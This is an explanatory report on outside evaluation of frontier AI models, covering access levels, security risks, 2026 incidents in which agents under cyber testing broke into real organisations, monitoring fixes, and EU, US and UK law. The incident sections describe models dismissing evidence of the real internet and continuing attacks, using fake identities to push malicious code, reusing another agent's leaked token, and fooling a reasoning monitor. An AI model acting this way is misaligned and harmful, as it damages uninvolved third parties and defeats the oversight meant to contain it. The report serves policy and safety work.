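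An evaluator of a system that acts through tools would also need to know which versions of the model are running inside the company, what each can access and which monitors cover it. The evaluator would need to see the alerts and how staff responded to them. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, METR proposes to investigate incidents by examining transcripts, interviewing employees and studying the training conditions that may have encouraged the behaviour.

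In November 2026 OpenAI announced agreements that cover part of this. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR will assess alignment and monitoring during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model through rewards. Apollo will receive records of flagged behaviour and of interventions. They will help Apollo judge how well OpenAI responds to the problems it detects, but they cannot include an agent that nobody connected to a monitor. To find such an agent, an evaluator would have to compare the monitoring records with an independent list of the agents running on the company's computers.

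## What can go wrong when outsiders get access, and how is it prevented?

External evaluators may hold information that a rival or a foreign intelligence service would pay for, such as a list of every agent running inside an AI company and what each can reach. Developers often cite the risk of a leak as a reason to refuse deeper access. A second danger, which got much less attention until July 2026, is that an agent under test may reach and damage computers unrelated to the test. The two dangers need different protections. Keeping a model's weights on the developer's servers does not stop the model from breaking into another company's computers, and an evaluator can still lose a laptop full of internal reports even if the test machine is cut off from the internet.

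### What could leak, and through which kind of access

Hurel and colleagues sorted the security risks of outside evaluation into seven categories. Their work for RUSI, which Google supported, drew on 39 experts.

| Risk | What happens | An example the paper gives |
|---|---|---|
| Model theft | Someone gets a working copy, by taking the weights or by distillation (training a new model on the old one's answers) | OpenAI's claim in 2025 that DeepSeek may have distilled its models |
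| Capability reconstruction | Someone learns enough about the training to build a similar model | A former Google employee whom US prosecutors charged with stealing secrets about its AI data centres |
| Model manipulation | Someone alters the model itself, which affects all later users | WormGPT, a criminal chatbot built on an open model |
| Safety bypass | Someone gets round the safeguards without altering the model | EchoLeak, a flaw that let a malicious email extract private data from Microsoft 365 Copilot |
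| Accidental exposure | A mistake makes sensitive material available | The leak of Meta's LLaMA in 2023 |
| Credential compromise | Someone steals an evaluator's password or access token | The theft of tokens from Salesloft's Drift chatbot in 2025 |
| Access persistence | An account keeps working after the evaluation ends | A folder that an Anthropic contractor left open to anyone |

The paper acknowledges that few of these examples involve evaluators. Only the LLaMA leak began with outside researchers who had permission to use the model. Meta had given them the model's weights, and the full model soon appeared on a file-sharing network.

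The paper's Access–Risk Matrix rates how much each type of access contributes to each risk. "High" means the attack would be much harder without that access, "medium" means the access makes the attack noticeably easier, and "low" means the access contributes only indirectly. A dash means there is no rating. The table omits the configuration type of access and a column on what an attacker could do with the model afterwards.

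| Type of access | Model theft | Capability reconstruction | Manipulation | Safety bypass | Accidental exposure | Credential compromise | Access persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries and outputs | Medium | Low | – | High | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Reading internals | High | Medium | – | Medium | High | Medium | – |
| Changing internals | Medium | – | High | High | Medium | Medium | High |
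| Training data | – | High | Medium | Low | High | Medium | – |
| Evaluation data and results | – | Medium | Low | Medium | High | Medium | – |
| Environment and scaffolding | – | – | – | Medium | – | – | High |
| Computing infrastructure | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | Medium | High | High |

Hurel and colleagues conclude that changing a model's internals is the riskiest type of access, and their ratings support this. They also conclude that queries and evaluation results carry the least risk overall, but the table supports this less clearly. Access to the environment and scaffolding has only two ratings, although another table in the paper also links it to credential compromise. They call the ratings indicative and expect to revise them.

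The matrix also doesn't show how much risk an evaluator adds. Queries have a "high" rating for safety bypass, but every customer of a released model can send queries, so one more person doing so adds little risk. An evaluator adds risk mainly through access that customers lack, such as access to a helpful-only version or an unreleased model.

Ordinary customers have sometimes had more than the developer intended. Hurel and colleagues cite a 2024 result by Nicholas Carlini and others, *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, which used token probabilities to work out part of a model's design. The last step of a language model turns a list of *d* internal numbers, *h*, into a score for every token in its vocabulary by multiplying them by a table of weights, *W*:

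*z* = *W* *h*

If the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens and *d* is 2,048, each reply has 100,000 scores, all computed from 2,048 numbers. Someone who collects the full list of scores for each of 3,000 prompts will find that only 2,048 of the lists are independent and the rest are combinations of them. That reveals *d*, the width of the model, which developers often keep secret. Further calculation recovers *W* itself, up to a change of coordinates. Carlini's team did this to two small OpenAI models for under $20. OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to make the attack harder.

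The attack exposed only one layer of the model. It is a reason to limit and log an evaluator's requests for token probabilities, but a weak reason to refuse them, because a known evaluator under contract is easier to monitor than the public was.

### Protecting weights and secrets

De facto white-box access keeps a model's weights on the developer's servers, so the evaluator has no copy to leak. The evaluator sends the developer a program, and the servers run it on the model and return only the results. The developer can also cap how much data the servers return. If the weights take up one terabyte and the cap is one gigabyte a day, copying them would take 1,000 days.

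A cap that tight would also obstruct honest work. One layer's activations for 100,000 tokens, at 10,000 two-byte numbers per token, take up two gigabytes. The evaluator would have to run probes on the developer's servers and export only the scores. And a cap doesn't protect secrets that fit on one page, such as the recipe for the training data.

Remote testing also puts the evaluator's secrets at risk, because a developer that can read the test questions could train its next model on them. Secure enclaves are meant to protect both parties. An enclave is part of a processor that keeps its contents encrypted, even from the people who run the machine, and can issue a signed statement of which program it has loaded. The evaluator could check that the model has the agreed fingerprint without seeing the weights, and the developer would not see the questions. But the model's answers can still reveal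 something about it, and researchers have repeatedly extracted secrets from enclaves by measuring side effects such as timing. Hurel and colleagues list such side-channel attacks among the ways to steal a model.

A guarded room on the developer's premises is less technically demanding. Evaluators leave their phones outside, use the developer's computers and take away only notes that someone has checked. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) calls on-site evaluation "the preferred but currently unfeasible format" and devotes most of its security discussion to remote testing. A room is better suited to reading documents than to running agents for a month. The developer can also easily see what the evaluators are looking for, and evaluators who have to bring in their own tests can't keep them fully secret.

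The other protections are ordinary office security measures. Accounts can expire automatically on the last day of the evaluation, which stops evaluators from keeping access afterward but makes it harder to repeat a suspicious result a week later. Separation of duties means that nobody can both request a data export and approve it. This protects against one dishonest or careless person, but it causes delays and fails if the requester and approver collude. The developer can also withhold the evaluator's findings from its commercial staff.

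Contracts can require evaluators to keep secrets, destroy data and report breaches quickly. They work best against parties with something to lose. A non-profit could not pay for the loss of a leading model's weights, and payment would not get the weights back. Contracts are more useful for information that loses its value with time, such as a release date. A body that both sides trust could also hold the secrets, as the FDA does with drug master files.

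Hurel and colleagues assign nearly all the technical controls to the developer, and most procedures and contract terms to both parties. Their list of controls has no entry for model manipulation, even though this is the risk that makes changing a model's internals so dangerous in their matrix. The closest control is isolated fine-tuning, which they list under jailbreaks. This would solve much of the problem if evaluators changed only a disposable copy of the model and the developer deleted it afterwards.

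The more advanced protections have barely been tried. Charnock and colleagues knew of no external white-box test of a closed model in January 2026, so nobody could say how often an enclave or a remote interface had failed in such a test. Developers can reasonably start with weaker access and short trials, but they also can't cite a record of evaluators leaking closed models.

### The tests that reached real systems

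The risk matrix lists almost no risks for environment and scaffolding, the type of access that includes an agent's tools and network connection. Hurel and colleagues considered human attackers and human mistakes, and deliberately left out harm that a model causes through its own misbehaviour. Within three months of their paper, several organisations disclosed harm of this kind.

| Who ran the test | Models | What was wrong with the set-up | Who was affected |
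|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model | The isolated environment had a flaw nobody knew about | Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets |
| Irregular, for Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5, a research model, and an early Claude Opus 4.6 | The internet was on by mistake, while the prompt told the model it was off | Three organisations in the first disclosure, others in a later one |
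| Irregular, for OpenAI | OpenAI models | The same mistake | The owner of a real website |
| Irregular, for Meta | Muse Spark | A similar mistake | One outside company |
| AISI | Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | The internet was on deliberately, without rules for its use | An open-source project, its maintainers and GitHub |

The Hugging Face breach is the only one in the table where a model broke out of an environment the testers had sealed. It happened in one of OpenAI's own evaluations, so restricting outsiders' access would not have prevented it. OpenAI brought in the security company CrowdStrike to check its account of the breach, and METR and Redwood Research to assess the models' behaviour (OpenAI, 2026).

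The disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that six of them had led to break-ins at three organisations. Irregular had built the test environments, and the two companies had misunderstood each other about whether the environments were connected to the internet. In four of the runs, the fictional target had the same name as a real company, and the model got into that company's database. In another, the model published a harmful software package that 15 real systems installed, including one at a security firm. In the sixth, the model compromised an unrelated company's application.

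None of the organisations that Anthropic reached had noticed the incidents. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, identified the incidents the next day and notified the organisations on 27 July. It later found a fourth incident, from January 2026, which its first search had missed. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.

Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. Such a rate is easy to overlook in a single evaluation, but developers run a great many. If each run carried that risk independently, the chance of at least one break-in over 50,000 runs would be:

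1 − (1 − 6/141,006)^50,000 ≈ 0.88, or 88%

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* attributes the main incident to a coincidence of names that its initial check had missed. It describes evaluations that run thousands of simulations, typically with a turnaround of 48 to 72 hours, which cannot leave much time for checking the network. Irregular also traces the issue to a single evaluation scenario, which is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account that each of the first three incidents involved a different scenario. One critic told The Record that "nothing in the post is falsifiable by an outside reader", because it gives no dates, does not name the people responsible for the fixes and offers no way to check them.

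ComplexDiscovery reports that Irregular operated the environments in the Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI cases, so one evaluator's mistake affected three developers. Using several evaluators would limit how many developers a single mistake affects, but each additional evaluator could also leak secrets.

AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models from the exercise in which AISI had left internet access on. Ten of the runs included actions outside the intended limits. Mythos 5 took 17 such actions across nine of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol took two in one of its 35 runs (3%). In the most serious case, an agent used fake identities to press a volunteer to accept malicious code, but the volunteer refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, although it acknowledges that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

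The agents also affected one another's tests. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol used an access token that another developer's agent had left in public view. Isolating each run from AISI's own systems did not isolate the runs from one another, because they could still interact over the internet.

### How much was the model's fault?

In July, Anthropic called its incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The models had written that they were in a simulation, as their instructions had told them. After a longer investigation, Anthropic changed its mind, and it now regrets relying so heavily on what the models wrote. It found that Mythos 5 had explained away strong evidence that it was on the real internet. When researchers reran parts of the test with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model more readily admitted possible harm but mostly carried on, stopping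 only when the evidence was unmistakable.

The research model stopped the attack on its own after identifying its target as real, which Anthropic found somewhat reassuring in July. But in most reruns from the same transcript, the model continued the attack, so the original outcome may have been luck.

If the models had simply believed a false statement, correcting the prompt would solve most of the problem. But a model that is reckless about harm needs a barrier that works even when the model understands the rules. Anthropic still thinks none of its incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

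### What the testers changed

Anthropic paused external cyber evaluations of its unreleased models for "several weeks", according to Reuters, and announced on 31 August that they had resumed. Its internal cyber evaluations had stopped only briefly, so for part of August only Anthropic could test its newest models for dangerous cyber abilities. The pause was justified because the incidents had happened in a partner's environment, but a long one would have left everyone dependent on the developer's own results.

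Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out what it now asks of partners who test unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards:

- The test environment has no internet access by default. It may connect only to the model, and the evaluator confirms this before each evaluation.
- The model first tries to escape, under close supervision and ideally inside a second isolated environment.
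- The evaluator checks that the task has a solution, because agents that cannot reach their target look for another one.
- The prompt lists what is in and out of scope, as an order ("You should not access the internet") instead of a claim that may be false ("You do not have internet access").
- A monitor follows the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic, and stops the run if it goes out of scope.

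Anthropic and the evaluator decide together, case by case, whether a test may use the internet. This arrangement is sensible, but it gives Anthropic a say in how realistic the evaluator's test can be.

In its 4 August post on third-party cyber evaluations, OpenAI mostly set out plans to review how it identifies risky tests, agrees their scope, handles requests for internet access or weaker safeguards, and learns about incidents. In a later post, it promised to give outside testers recommended security controls. AISI also paused its riskiest cyber tests. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced on 1 October that AISI could resume most of its work, with tighter control of internet access, live monitoring and redesigned tests.

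On 16 October, three American agencies, NIST, the NSA and CISA, published ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, calls them the federal government's most detailed guidance on securing test environments. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* lists several that go beyond Anthropic's rules. Testers should discard computing infrastructure after a single use where possible. They should place decoys, called canaries, outside the agent's permitted area to raise an alarm if the agent touches them. They should also have a policy for shutting agents down if a monitor fails, and confirm that the monitors, logs and shutdown controls work before restarting.

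InfoCom's *Έκκληση επιστημόνων για απομόνωση μοντέλων AI μετά τις παραβιάσεις σε δοκιμές* (2026) reports on a scientists' open letter with 499 signatories, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The signatories ask organisations that develop, run or test models with offensive cyber abilities to keep these models disconnected from the internet by default. They also call for an international body to set containment standards and for a public record of failures.

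### Realism against isolation

Irregular argues that some scenarios lose their value without internet access, because real attackers use the internet. Models can also more easily recognise an isolated network as a test.

In the incidents, several of the models made the reverse mistake and treated the real internet as a test. Mythos 5 took genuine security certificates as signs of a simulation because it did not recognise their issuers, and it took the date, 2026, as further proof. Evaluators have worked hard to make simulations look real, so a model that has encountered many of them has some reason to doubt everything it sees. An evaluator who also tells the model that nothing is real gives it another reason to dismiss evidence that it is on the real internet.

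Anthropic tried to reproduce the Mythos 5 incident in a safe simulation. Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in about 80% of runs, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%. The newer models did this only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated, so the simulation can't show what they would do to a real company, and testing that directly would be unethical.

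Evaluators can choose designs between a sealed box and the open internet.

| Design | What it preserves | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Sealed environment with tools installed beforehand | Most tests of technical skill | The evaluator forgets a tool the model needed |
| Simulated services, such as an imitation of GitHub or an email provider | Dealings with people and websites | The model notices gaps; building the imitation takes time |
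| Approved destinations, reached through a monitored gateway | Downloads of current software | An agent misuses an approved site |
| Open internet with live monitoring | Nearly everything | The monitor reacts too late or misses the action |

A list of approved destinations would have helped AISI little if it had included GitHub, where much of the misconduct took place. The evaluator could allow downloads from such a site but block account creation, messages and code submissions. This would have prevented the fake identities while still letting the agents download their tools. These restrictions are less reliable against an attack that only requires reading a page.

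Live monitoring is difficult because much of what a model does in a cyber test looks suspicious. Irregular puts incidents at fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. In 100,000 runs with ten incidents, a monitor that caught every incident and wrongly flagged 1% of the other runs would raise about 1,010 alarms, of which only about one in 100 would be real. An evaluator could stop every flagged run and lose only about 1% of runs, but those may be the ones in which the model got furthest, so the test could understate its capability. If people reviewed every alarm instead, they would soon become careless.

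The choice of monitor matters too. When Anthropic tested its new monitors on transcripts of its incidents, the ones that block actions in real time caught the behaviour reliably. An offline monitor that read the model's reasoning missed the Mythos 5 case because it judged, based on that reasoning, that everything was simulated. A monitor that checks only whether a connection leaves the internal network would be less likely to make this mistake.

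A sealed environment with a generous set of tools is probably good enough for testing technical skill, and it should be the default. Simulated services are better for testing whether an agent would deceive or pressure people, because evaluators should not test this on unsuspecting strangers. Open internet access is hardest to justify when the safeguards are off and the task is to attack something. An evaluator who thinks a test needs open access should have to show what the sealed version would miss.

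### Who should answer for the damage?

Responsibility is hard to divide after an incident because each party controls part of the test. In the Irregular cases, the evaluator had built the environment and left the internet connection open. Anthropic had supplied a model without its usual filters and a prompt that wrongly told the model it had no internet access. Neither had checked carefully enough. Anthropic wrote that it would approach the fixes as if it alone were responsible. That is a good approach for an engineering team, but it does not settle which party an injured company could sue.

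The American guidance defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that break its operator's limits. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* says the test is whether the agent departed from its mandate. This test is hard to apply to Opus 4.7. It was told to attack a company with a certain name, with no limits on where to look, and it attacked a real company with that name. The vaguer the instructions, the easier it is to argue that the agent followed them. A written scope therefore provides evidence of what the agent was allowed to do, as well as helping to control it.

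A fair rule would make whoever controls a safeguard responsible for it. The evaluator would normally be responsible for the network, and the developer for supplying the agreed version of the model and disclosing any misbehaviour it already knew about. If the developer hosts the test, it would be responsible for the network as well. But an injured company can't see this division and shouldn't have to work it out. It should be able to claim the full cost from either party and leave them to divide it under their contract.

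Small evaluators could not survive many such claims. Insurance would help, if insurers are willing to price a risk with so little history. The developer could also promise to cover the evaluator's losses, but an evaluator that depends on this promise may hesitate to publish results that embarrass the developer. A promise that applies regardless of the findings, and that the developer cannot withdraw during the evaluation, would reduce that hesitation.

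None of this helps a company that never learns of the break-in. Anthropic's earliest known incident went undiscovered for seven months and came to light only because staff were collecting transcripts for METR. Irregular wants developers and evaluators to agree in advance on how to share such evidence. The agreement should also require them to keep complete network logs and to warn anyone affected within a fixed number of hours, even if they still disagree about who was at fault.

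## What access does the law require?

Most of the external evaluators in those incidents had access because a developer had agreed to it in a contract. If the developer had refused, few laws would have entitled them to it. Legislators have given rights of access mainly to regulators and, for some products, to the bodies that certify those products. Private evaluators usually depend on what a developer offers, even where an official code calls for the developer to hire them.

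The EU's AI Act of 2024 contains the most detailed rules. It has separate requirements for general-purpose models and for AI systems in high-risk uses, such as recruitment or biometric identification.

| Who wants access | Where it comes from | The most they can get |
|---|---|---|
| A notified body certifying a high-risk system | Annex VII | The trained model and its relevant parameters, as a last resort |
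| A national authority checking high-risk systems on the market | Article 74 | Source code, as a last resort |
| The European Commission, examining a general-purpose model | Article 92 and a 2026 regulation | Everything the developer's employees can reach, and possibly more |
| An external evaluator whom the developer hires | A voluntary code of practice | "Adequate" access, which can include the model's internals |
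| A researcher whom no developer hires | Nothing in these provisions | Whatever the developer offers |

### High-risk systems: documents first, the model last

The European Commission's *Annex VII*, part of its online edition of the Act, lays down the order in which a notified body gets access:

1. It reads the technical documentation. Where its task requires this, it also gets full access to the training, validation and testing data, if appropriate through a remote connection.
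2. It can ask the provider for more evidence or further tests. If the provider's tests do not satisfy it, the notified body carries out its own.
3. If it still cannot judge the system, it can make a reasoned request for the model and its relevant parameters. It must first have exhausted all other reasonable means and found them insufficient, and EU law on trade secrets still applies.

The notified body may also visit the premises where the provider designs and tests the system, and may test it again during later audits.

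Suppose a company wants to certify a face-recognition system. The notified body finds few older women in the training data and asks for a separate error rate for them. If the company's test is too small, the notified body runs a larger one. By then it will probably have its answer without examining the model's weights. Leaving the weights until last works well for failures that an ordinary test can measure, but badly for a hidden response to a secret password, because the documents and tests would look satisfactory and the notified body would have no grounds for asking to see more.

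Many high-risk systems never go to a notified body. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, providers of recruitment and credit-scoring systems assess their own systems. Providers of biometric systems can often do this too if they follow official standards in full. For AI in products that already need outside certification, the notified body that usually certifies the product also assesses the AI, and it has the same rights to access data and models.

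National market surveillance authorities check systems after they go on sale. The European Commission's *Article 74* gives them full access to the documentation and datasets where they need it. They can see source code only if they need it to assess conformity and checks based on the provider's data and documents "have been exhausted or proved insufficient". This condition is slightly easier to meet than the one in Annex VII, which requires that those checks have been exhausted and have also proved insufficient.

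Source code is a poor last resort for testing a language model, because the model's behaviour depends mostly on its weights. General product law gives the authorities other powers, such as buying samples under a cover identity and reverse-engineering them. But if a system runs on its provider's servers, a sample may be only a user account.

None of these high-risk rules applies yet. The EU's 2026 amendments postponed them to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products, as Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* reports.

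### The Commission's power to examine general-purpose models

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises developers of general-purpose models. Article 92 of the EU AI Act allows it to evaluate a model to check the developer's compliance if the information it has already requested is insufficient. It may also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models, particularly after a warning from the Commission's scientific panel. For that purpose, it does not first have to find the requested information insufficient.

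Article 92 mentions access through APIs, other technical means and source code. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, adopted on 20 July 2026, is much more specific. It lets the European Commission request the weights, access to the servers that host the model, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while someone is using it. The Commission can have every level of access that the developer gives its own employees.

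Each decision must specify the means, conditions and deadline. It may also set a minimum speed and capacity, so the Commission could ask for enough computing power to run 100 agents at once. The developer must remove any limits that would materially obstruct the evaluation. This goes beyond AL3, the deepest level of access that Charnock and colleagues propose for external evaluators.

The Commission may also make the developer switch off logs of what the evaluators do, where this is necessary to protect the evaluation. This keeps the test questions secret. But the developer would also use those logs to notice someone copying the weights, so the Commission would have to watch for that itself.

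It can appoint independent experts to do the work. When it judges their independence, it must consider their contracts with any developer over at least the previous 12 months, but such contracts don't automatically disqualify them. An automatic ban would exclude much of the available experience, because METR, Apollo Research and Irregular have all worked with leading developers recently. The developer can object to an expert in writing.

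The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) gives the maximum fine as 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with an annual turnover of €20 billion could therefore owe up to €600 million for refusing access.

So far the Commission has publicly confirmed sending only written questions. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first ones to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August and reports that they covered independent external evaluations and monitoring after release.

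The Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the agents that had escaped their test environments. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that it sent them on the Friday before 9 November, while Bloomberg's sources say it approached the companies in October. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the companies had reported incidents to the AI Office. But the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press.

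In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies, possibly that month. A Commission spokesperson replied that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers. The Commission can demand access to a model without first opening such proceedings. It is also building its own secure environments for testing advanced models, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), which relays a report by the German technology site heise.

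Its authority over models a developer uses only internally is less certain. Bloomberg notes that the Act exempts research, although its sources thought the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk.

### What the Code of Practice promises external evaluators

Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, including by trying to make them misbehave. One of the Act's recitals allows this testing to be internal or external, although Virkkunen described outside testing of very capable models as an obligation under the Act. The clear expectation of outside testing comes from the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document that developers can follow to show compliance. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025, while Meta declined. A developer that has not signed can try to show compliance in another way.

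Appendices 3.4 and 3.5 of the Code's safety and security chapter set out the relevant terms, which the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) summarises. Signatories must have qualified independent evaluators assess their models for systemic risk. They are exempt only if the model is already proven to be about as safe as another one, or if they cannot find qualified evaluators after reasonable efforts.

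Both exemptions leave room for abuse. Under the exemption for similar models, small differences could add up over a chain of models, as they can under the 510(k) route for medical devices, and the developer judges similarity largely from its own tests. The exemption for a failed search is fair when no suitable evaluator exists, but a developer could also make its search fail by offering only a week of access and a restrictive contract. The AI Office could discourage this by asking which evaluators refused and why.

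| | In-house evaluators | External evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | Adequate for the evaluation, which may include activations, gradients, token scores, the chain of thought and the version with the fewest safeguards | The same standard |
| Time | Adequate, with at least 20 business days as a guide for most evaluations | The same standard |
| When they test | At several points during development, and in the full assessment before release | Mainly in the full assessment |
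| Extra conditions | Set by their employer | Relevant expertise, plus security and confidentiality measures |

The Code does not promise access parity, which would give external evaluators the same access as the developer's own testers, although its written terms for the two groups look almost equal. An internal team might work with a model for six months and an external team for 20 business days, and the developer could describe both periods as adequate. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which reproduces the Code, also provides for lighter tests throughout development that need not meet the standards of Appendix 3. Developers will normally run these tests themselves, so their staff can watch an ability emerge while external evaluators see only the result.

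### Why nobody has defined adequate access

The Code covers risks that require different kinds of access. An evaluator testing whether a model can explain how to make a pathogen needs a helpful-only version and help from biologists. One investigating whether the model hides its intentions may need its activations and months of internal records. A single list of required access would either give the first evaluator unnecessary secrets or be too limited for the second. The Code therefore makes the depth of assessment proportionate to the risk, so someone must estimate the risk before deciding how thorough the assessment should be.

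The developer usually estimates how much access an evaluator needs. The AI Office can disagree later, but it has not published a decision that an evaluator received too little access, so developers and evaluators have no precedents to cite when they negotiate.

The European Commission is still collecting opinions on this question. In June, its *Call for participants* (2026) invited experts to discuss how independent and qualified an external evaluator should be. A second *Call for participants*, published on 27 November, announced a January 2027 workshop on embedded evaluators, who would get access like an employee's for an extended period. It asks what access and duration could be appropriate, how to settle disputes about scope, and on what grounds a developer might delay publication. Until the Commission answers these questions, developers and evaluators will have to agree between themselves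 on what is "appropriate".

The Commission avoids this difficulty when it evaluates a model itself, because its own decision specifies what is appropriate. The regulation is hardly more precise than the Code about how much access a given test needs, but it lets the evaluator's side decide.

### American laws rely mostly on disclosure

No state measure in the table gives independent evaluators a general right to test a model. The table shows the two California bills as introduced.

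| Measure | What it requires or proposes | Does an outsider get a right to access? |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Large developers publish a safety framework and a report on each new model | No, only disclosure |
| New York RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Similar disclosure, and reports of safety incidents to the state within 72 hours | No, only disclosure |
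| Illinois SB 315 | Annual audits from 2028 | Indirectly, for the auditor a developer appoints |
| California SB 813, introduced in 2025 | State-approved private bodies certify developers, which gain some protection from lawsuits | Indirectly, if a developer wants the certificate |
| California AB 1405, introduced in 2025 | AI auditors enrol with the state and follow rules of conduct | No, it regulates the auditors |
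| Federal FRONTIER Act | A bill in Congress | No, unless Congress passes a version that grants one |

SB 53 requires large developers to describe their approach to using third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When reporting on a new model, they must also state how much outside evaluators took part. A developer that used none could probably comply by saying so. An earlier version of the bill would have required annual outside audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement before passing the bill.

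Disclosure still has some value, because customers and journalists can see when a developer used no outside evaluators, and a false statement can lead to a penalty. But a report can be vague about the access behind a test. Legislators could fix this with little added burden by requiring developers to list the access each evaluator received and the access it requested but did not get.

A legal duty to undergo an audit is a stronger guarantee of access, since an auditor has to see something to do the work. How much the auditor sees depends on what the law requires the audit to determine. An audit of whether a company followed its own safety framework might not include access to the model. An independent laboratory that no company has appointed would still have no right to see anything.

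SB 813 would have used an incentive instead of an order. A developer that wanted protection from lawsuits would presumably have had to satisfy the certifier's requests. But a developer that did not need the protection could have declined, as with the FDA's idea of a master file for AI models.

At the federal level, leading developers signed a voluntary accord in September 2026 that includes work with outside auditors or evaluators. NPR reported that the accord signalled no government regulation for now.

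### The United Kingdom relies on agreement

Britain's AISI is one of the most experienced government evaluators, but no statute entitles it to access a new model before release. It relies on developers agreeing to provide their models, and it does not always get the models' full reasoning. British regulators do have compulsory powers within their own fields. For example, the data protection regulator can order an assessment of how a company handles personal data, but this would not entitle it to test whether a model can plan a cyberattack. The independent experts who chaired the drafting of the EU Code's safety chapter still cited AISI to the Commission as an example, because it recruits strong technical staff and pays them well.

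### Should the law fix the terms?

An evaluator that depends on a developer's permission is in a weak position to ask for more access. NPR describes a "lopsided power dynamic" when there are no uniform rules. The developer can shorten the test, withhold a version of the model or choose a less demanding evaluator next time. A legal minimum for access would limit this, and would also protect cautious developers from rivals that save time by refusing outside evaluators.

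Some outside testers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-6 Astra had far less than the 20 business days in the voluntary guidance, although both models were released after the Code was published. The developers might argue that short tests were adequate alongside the rest of their assessment, and the Code's wording allows that argument.

In an open letter, The Future Society and other organisations ask the Commission to use all its powers, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The letter's supporters include the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The organisations argue that the most demanding obligations rest on developers' own declarations, so the EU needs to be able to check such things as evaluation results and the use of computing power.

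A legal right to access does not ensure that an authority can assess a model. Virkkunen said that companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing, in which case even an honest report will leave things out. The authority also needs staff who can use its access. In a statement reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, the chairs of the Code's safety chapter wrote that the Commission's AI safety unit should grow to 100 staff. They had assumed that only about 5 to 15 developers would fall under the strictest rules, but they warned that the Act's threshold for computing power, 10^25 operations in training, could soon cover hundreds of models.

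The main argument for standards is that testing methods change faster than statutes. A law drafted in 2023 might have guaranteed access to token probabilities without mentioning the chain of thought or an agent's scaffold. Developers would then have had a good excuse to refuse access to both. They might also offer no more than the legal minimum.

Christoph (2026), in *The EU's Real AI Leverage*, argues that evaluations need to be standardized enough that a regulator in one country can interpret results from another. A developer could then prepare one package of tests and documents instead of a separate one for each government. Evaluators would also save time because they would not have to negotiate every arrangement from scratch.

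But standards also take time, and the EU postponed its high-risk rules partly because the technical standards were not ready. Developers know their models best and can afford to send people to every meeting, so a committee may settle on the access they already provide. If a standard remains voluntary, the developer that most needs examining can ignore it.

Legislators can avoid most of the problem of outdated lists by defining the required access by its purpose. The Commission's regulation already does this by naming weights, source code and hosting only as examples and forbidding restrictions that would materially obstruct the test. A law for external evaluators could similarly require developers to provide the access that the agreed test needs, for a minimum period, and to give written reasons for any refusal. Standards could then specify the tools for each kind of test, and a regulator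 could settle disputes.

A right to model weights would be easier to defend for evaluators whom a regulator has approved than for anyone who asks, because sharing weights carries real security risks. The Commission, for instance, can check its experts' precautions before it appoints them. The regulator would also have to protect its approvals from the developer's influence, because an evaluator whose next contract depends on the developer may never use its right to the weights.

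## What access do outside evaluators get in practice?

The law lets developers set most of the terms, so an outside evaluator gets whatever access it can negotiate. In 2026 this access ranged from four business days with an unreleased model to months of work inside a developer's offices. How much the public learns depends on other terms in the same agreements, such as who pays the evaluator, which employees it may interview and what it may publish.

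### Short tests before release

Most outside evaluators test a model in the last weeks before its release. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reports that the company gave GPT-5's evaluators early versions of the model and some of its own test results. Where necessary, OpenAI also agreed not to store their data, which helps keep test questions secret. Groups working on biology and cybersecurity tested the model with and without its safeguards, and several organisations could read its chain of thought.

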